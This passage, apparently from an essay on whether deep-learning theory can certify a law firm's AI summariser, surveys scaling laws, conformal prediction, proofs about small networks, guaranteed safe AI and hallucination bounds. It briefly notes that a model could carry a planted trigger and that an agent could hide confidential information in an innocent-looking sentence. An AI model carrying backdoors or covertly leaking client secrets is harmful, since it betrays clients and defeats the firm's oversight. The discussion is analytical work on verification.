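Grote and colleagues describe another way to limit the problem, proposed by Stefan Buijsman. He argues that a belief can be justified if the process that produced it is reliable over a *local* range of cases similar to the actual one. The range must be wide enough that a correct answer isn't an accident. This rules out using either all questions or only her own as the reference class. The proposal still needs a measure of similarity, because two contracts that look alike to a lawyer may not be alike for the model.

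The partner often doesn't need an exact figure. Suppose an undetected mistake would cost the firm 50 times as much as having a lawyer check the answer. She should then have it checked whenever the chance of a mistake is more than 2%. Every estimate that takes account of the subject is 30% or more, so she should have the answer checked whichever of them she prefers, even though the overall error rate of 1% is below the threshold. By the rule of three, she would need to see about 150 correct answers in a row on charters before she could rely on a later model for them without checking, and a firm that rarely sees a charter might take years to collect that many.

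## Could theory take over part of the work?

A theory would help a firm most with documents it rarely sees, such as ship charters, because the firm can't easily build up a record of its model's work on them. Theory might offer an *explanation* of why the model succeeds, a *prediction* of how well a model will do before anyone tests it, or a *certificate*, meaning a proven limit on how often it fails. It can provide one of these without the others. Kepler's laws predicted the positions of the planets decades before Newton explained why the laws held, and the Hoeffding margin certifies a tested model without explaining why it succeeds. Most current theory of deep learning is meant to explain or predict, but the partner mainly needs a certificate.

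### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues, who concede that theory plays little part in daily practice, expect this to change. They predict a theory resembling physics, which they call *learning mechanics*. It would calculate how coarse quantities such as the average loss change during training, without following every parameter. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

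1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. A network that only multiplies matrices learns the strongest patterns in its data first, and the equations give the timing.
2. Networks become easier to analyse as their size goes to infinity. Depending on how theorists scale the output, the internal features of an infinitely wide network either stay fixed or adapt to the data.
3. Some measurements follow simple laws, even though billions of parameters contribute to them.
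4. Theorists can calculate how certain training settings should change with a model's size.
5. Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

One of the simple laws concerns the *learning rate*, η, which sets the size of each training step. If the loss is shaped like a bowl with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so when λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers trained image classifiers using all the training data in every step, the loss's greatest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Theorists have a good explanation for why it stays there, but not for why it rises in realistic networks.

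The work on training settings has already saved developers money. With the right scaling rules, they can find a good learning rate on a small model and use it for a much larger one, where trying many values would be expensive.

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case, which is sensible given how loose the classical bounds turned out to be. But predictions that rest on approximations are only as trustworthy as their track record, so anyone who relied on learning mechanics would still be relying on empirical evidence, both about the theory's past predictions and about the model's past answers.

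They hope that the theory will eventually provide rigorous foundations for AI safety, but expect it to take considerable time to reach language models. They place learning mechanics furthest from what they call a model's psychology, which includes its capabilities, personality and goals, and so covers questions such as whether a summariser would leak a client's secrets. They expect *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks, to connect the two.

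### Forecasting the loss

The most successful predictions so far come from *scaling laws*, which relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it trains on. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, fitted this formula to the results of its training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens, because no model can predict text perfectly. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) gives the published constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

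For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.95. The model's limited size accounts for 0.175 of this and the limited text for 0.084. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by about 0.037, while doubling the text would lower it by only 0.015. (These figures are an extrapolation, since the fitted runs used far less text.)

Developers use such calculations to decide how to spend a fixed amount of computing. DeepMind had trained its earlier model Gopher with 280 billion parameters. According to the formula, the best use of the same amount of computing was to train a model of about 40 billion parameters on much more text. Other methods in the paper gave a somewhat larger size, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Gopher.

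The original fit nevertheless contained mistakes. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the published formula didn't match the data and that its confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the developers had probably done fewer than 500. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the published constants were rounded too much. The corrected fit agrees with the original paper's other methods, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the practical advice.

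The accuracy of a scaling formula also depends on which training runs it is fitted to. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula fitted a full grid of model sizes and data amounts very well (R² = 0.995). With a sparser set of runs, the fit was worse (0.954) and the error on the most distant predictions was four times as large. A modified formula reduced that error to about a sixth of its size. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers, reports that no known procedure guarantees a good fit.

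*From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. People trust such a law because it has worked on earlier models, and the partner trusts her summariser for the same kind of reason.

### Where the exponents come from

Developers could use a theory that explained scaling laws to predict when those laws would fail. It should also be able to derive the exponents, such as α and β, before anyone trains a model. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings.

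Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have come closest. They consider a model limited only by its amount of training text, and argue that more text helps mainly by letting the model use words from further back. The derivation has three steps:

- The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−b). With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). The model can learn from a correlation only if it exceeds the noise, so its useful range grows as P^(1/2b).
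- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its minimum as n^(−g).
- Putting the useful range into the second formula gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−g/2b).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the measured values g = 0.325 and b = 0.88 predict an exponent of 0.185, so doubling the text should reduce the excess loss by about 12%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the learning curves of small models trained on the same text.

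This is an advance, because nobody adjusted the exponents to fit the learning curves. But measuring g required trained language models, so the prediction doesn't come from the text alone. The tests also covered a useful range of only a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for models that train on trillions of tokens and read 100,000 or more at once.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue instead that the exponent for training time is about one third whatever text a model is trained on, because of the way models turn internal scores into probabilities. As a model becomes confident about the next token, the signal that drives learning fades at a fixed rate. The exponent for the amount of text should then also be about one third, since developers mostly use each piece of text once. One third falls between the two estimates of Chinchilla's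 exponent, which was 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in the corrected one.

Under this theory, the text affects the coefficients, such as B, but not the exponents. The two accounts may apply to different situations, since Cagnetta and colleagues study models that have too little text, while Liu and Gore think that today's pretraining is limited by the number of training steps. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (September 2026) reports further exponents near one third but says the origin of the power laws is debated.

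### From loss to particular abilities

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, the firm wouldn't know how well a future model will summarise contracts. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On others, it got worse, moved up and down, or stayed flat before a sudden jump.

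The result can also depend on details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The two studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. Lourie and colleagues also found that measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages could change which training data seemed better.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more hopeful. They skip the loss and predict accuracy, Q, directly from the amount of computing, C:

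−log Q = A/C^α

If ten times the computing halves the left-hand side of the formula, a model's accuracy would rise from 25% to 50%, then to 71% and 84% with each further tenfold increase. The formula was fitted to smaller models and used to predict the scores of others trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 points for school arithmetic.

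They used well-known benchmarks, kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed, and fitted the formula only to scores at least 5 points above guessing. The method can therefore extend a trend that has already begun, but it can't predict an ability that smaller models don't show at all. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls it a challenge to reliably predict performance on particular tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they were trained on the same data, even when their designs differ. This evidence is more useful to a developer comparing her own models than to a customer comparing models from two companies.

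### An ideal learner

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* starts from an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, not from how networks train. Suppose a rule uses only the numbers 0 to 18, starting again at 0 after 18, and leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged, including 0. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, and it turns 0 into 9.

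Classical theory recommends choosing from a small class of rules, but these two rules each belong to a class of just 361. Every learner also needs a built-in bias, which can't originally come from experience with earlier problems, because inferring a good bias from them is itself a learning problem.

*Solomonoff induction*, which dates from the 1960s, considers every possible computer program and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of its length. The new paper instead counts only the information that the learner doesn't already have. For instance, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who owns a copy can refer to it in three words. With this change, another predictor can beat the ideal learner only to the extent that its code already contained information about the data.

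That guarantee only means that the ideal learner does nearly as well as any method available to it, and all of those methods may be bad at predicting charters. No computer can run the ideal learner, because that would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. There is preliminary evidence that leading language models roughly approximate it. If they do, that would help explain why one training method works for so many tasks, but it wouldn't give an error rate for any particular model.

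### A guaranteed list of answers

A certificate doesn't require a theory of how the model learned. *Inaugural Lecture Machine learning* (Gammerman, 2025), the text of a 1996 talk, describes a program that chose between nine diagnoses for patients with abdominal pain. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 76% for consultants. A doctor using it would want to know which diagnoses were likely to be wrong. *Conformal prediction*, which Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and others later developed, gives a list of possible answers that is longer when the prediction is less certain.

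Suppose the firm's model reads a lease and gives probabilities for three answers: the tenant cannot sublet, can sublet with the landlord's consent, or can sublet freely. The firm wants a shortlist of these answers that includes the right one at least 90% of the time.

1. Lawyers find the right answer for 99 randomly chosen leases, and the firm records the probability that the model gave it each time.
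2. The firm sorts these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest. Say the 90th is 0.20.
3. For a new lease, it lists every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives the three answers 70%, 25% and 5%, the list contains the first two.

The proof assumes that the new lease is another draw from the same pile. The probability the model gives to the lease's right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, in which case the right answer is on the list.

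The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the 100 leases is equally likely, a slightly weaker assumption than i.i.d. sampling. The guarantee holds however the model works, although a bad model produces long lists. But a ship charter isn't exchangeable with leases, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The 90% is also an average, so the list could be wrong for every lease of some rare type. For a 99.9% guarantee, the firm would need at least 999 checked leases, because with fewer the method has to list every possible answer.

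Nobody can list all the acceptable summaries of a contract, so conformal prediction has to be adapted for free text. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this by removing a model's least certain claims until the rest are all correct with a chosen probability. This protects against false statements in a contract summary, but the summary may then leave out a clause the client needed to know about.

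### Proofs about small models

Conformal prediction still needs a sample of checked answers, but in 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove how accurate a model is from its parameters alone. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers, each between 0 and 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can run the model on all of them and find its exact accuracy. However, each extra number multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

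A shorter proof has to use some understanding of the model, for example that it gives most weight to the largest number in its input. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees, but a more faithful account of the model's mechanism made the guarantees stronger. The main obstacle was small irregularities in the parameters that followed no pattern. These may largely cancel out in practice, but unless this can be shown, the proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the worst direction.

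Wilson Wu and colleagues later studied small networks that learn certain algebraic operations. Their proofs took about a third as long to run as checking every input, but guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks. These are still toy tasks. A model that summarises contracts has too many possible inputs to check, and there is no mathematical definition of a correct summary.

If the method ever worked on full-size models, a proof covering every input would have to account for a planted trigger, even one that no feasible amount of testing would find.

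### Proofs about the world

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed an approach called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. Unlike a safety case, which may rest on evidence and judgement, this approach requires a proof, though it may be a proof that the probability of harm is below some limit.

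People may not need to understand the AI itself. It could submit each plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a much simpler program could check the proof. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the checker could be trustworthy even if the AI were not.

Part of this would be feasible at the law firm. If the firm wants its agent to email only the addresses in the client's file, programmers can state that rule precisely and prove that a small filter enforces it. But the rule doesn't stop the agent from telling one client something confidential about another, or from hiding a secret in an innocent-looking sentence. Ruling out such leaks would require a formal definition of confidential information and a model of what each reader already knows and could work out.

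Critics object that for the harms people worry about most, writing the specification and the world model is the hardest part. A proof applies to the real world only as far as the world model is accurate, and people have to check its accuracy by observation. Defenders can reply that a cautious model, which allows for more possibilities than will occur, may be enough. This works well for a filter on addresses, which has few possibilities to cover, but a model of people and language that is cautious enough to be safe may rule out nearly everything useful.

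### Errors that theory predicts

Theory can also show that some errors are unavoidable under stated conditions. In 2023 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower limit on how often certain language models *hallucinate*, meaning that they produce plausible but false statements. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. It says roughly that

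hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

The share is measured in the training data, which the theorem assumes contain no false statements. Here, a model is *calibrated* if the statements it produces with a given probability are, taken together, about as common in the real distribution as in its output. The small terms become negligible when there are many training examples and far more plausible falsehoods than truths.

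The reasoning goes back to a wartime method of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20% of the facts in a large sample occur only once, then about 20% of further draws will be facts that aren't in the sample. A calibrated model trained on this sample must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that aren't in the sample. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and most are false.

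The theorem doesn't imply that every language model must hallucinate. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be calibrated. The theorem also sets no such limit for facts that appear many times in the training data, or for arithmetic, where the answer follows from a rule.

In 2025 Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues extended the argument beyond arbitrary facts. They considered a test in which a pretrained model classifies answers as valid or invalid, when half are valid and half are not. The model counts an answer as valid if it gives it a high enough probability. They showed that the rate at which the model produces errors is at least about twice its error rate on this test, again minus small terms. If it misclassifies 15% of the answers, it will produce errors at least about 30% of the time.

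They also argued that hallucinations survive post-training because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right.

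The theorem gives the law firm a reason to be wary of asking the model to recall an obscure case. It doesn't imply the same error rate for summaries, because the model is given the contract, which contains the facts a summary needs.
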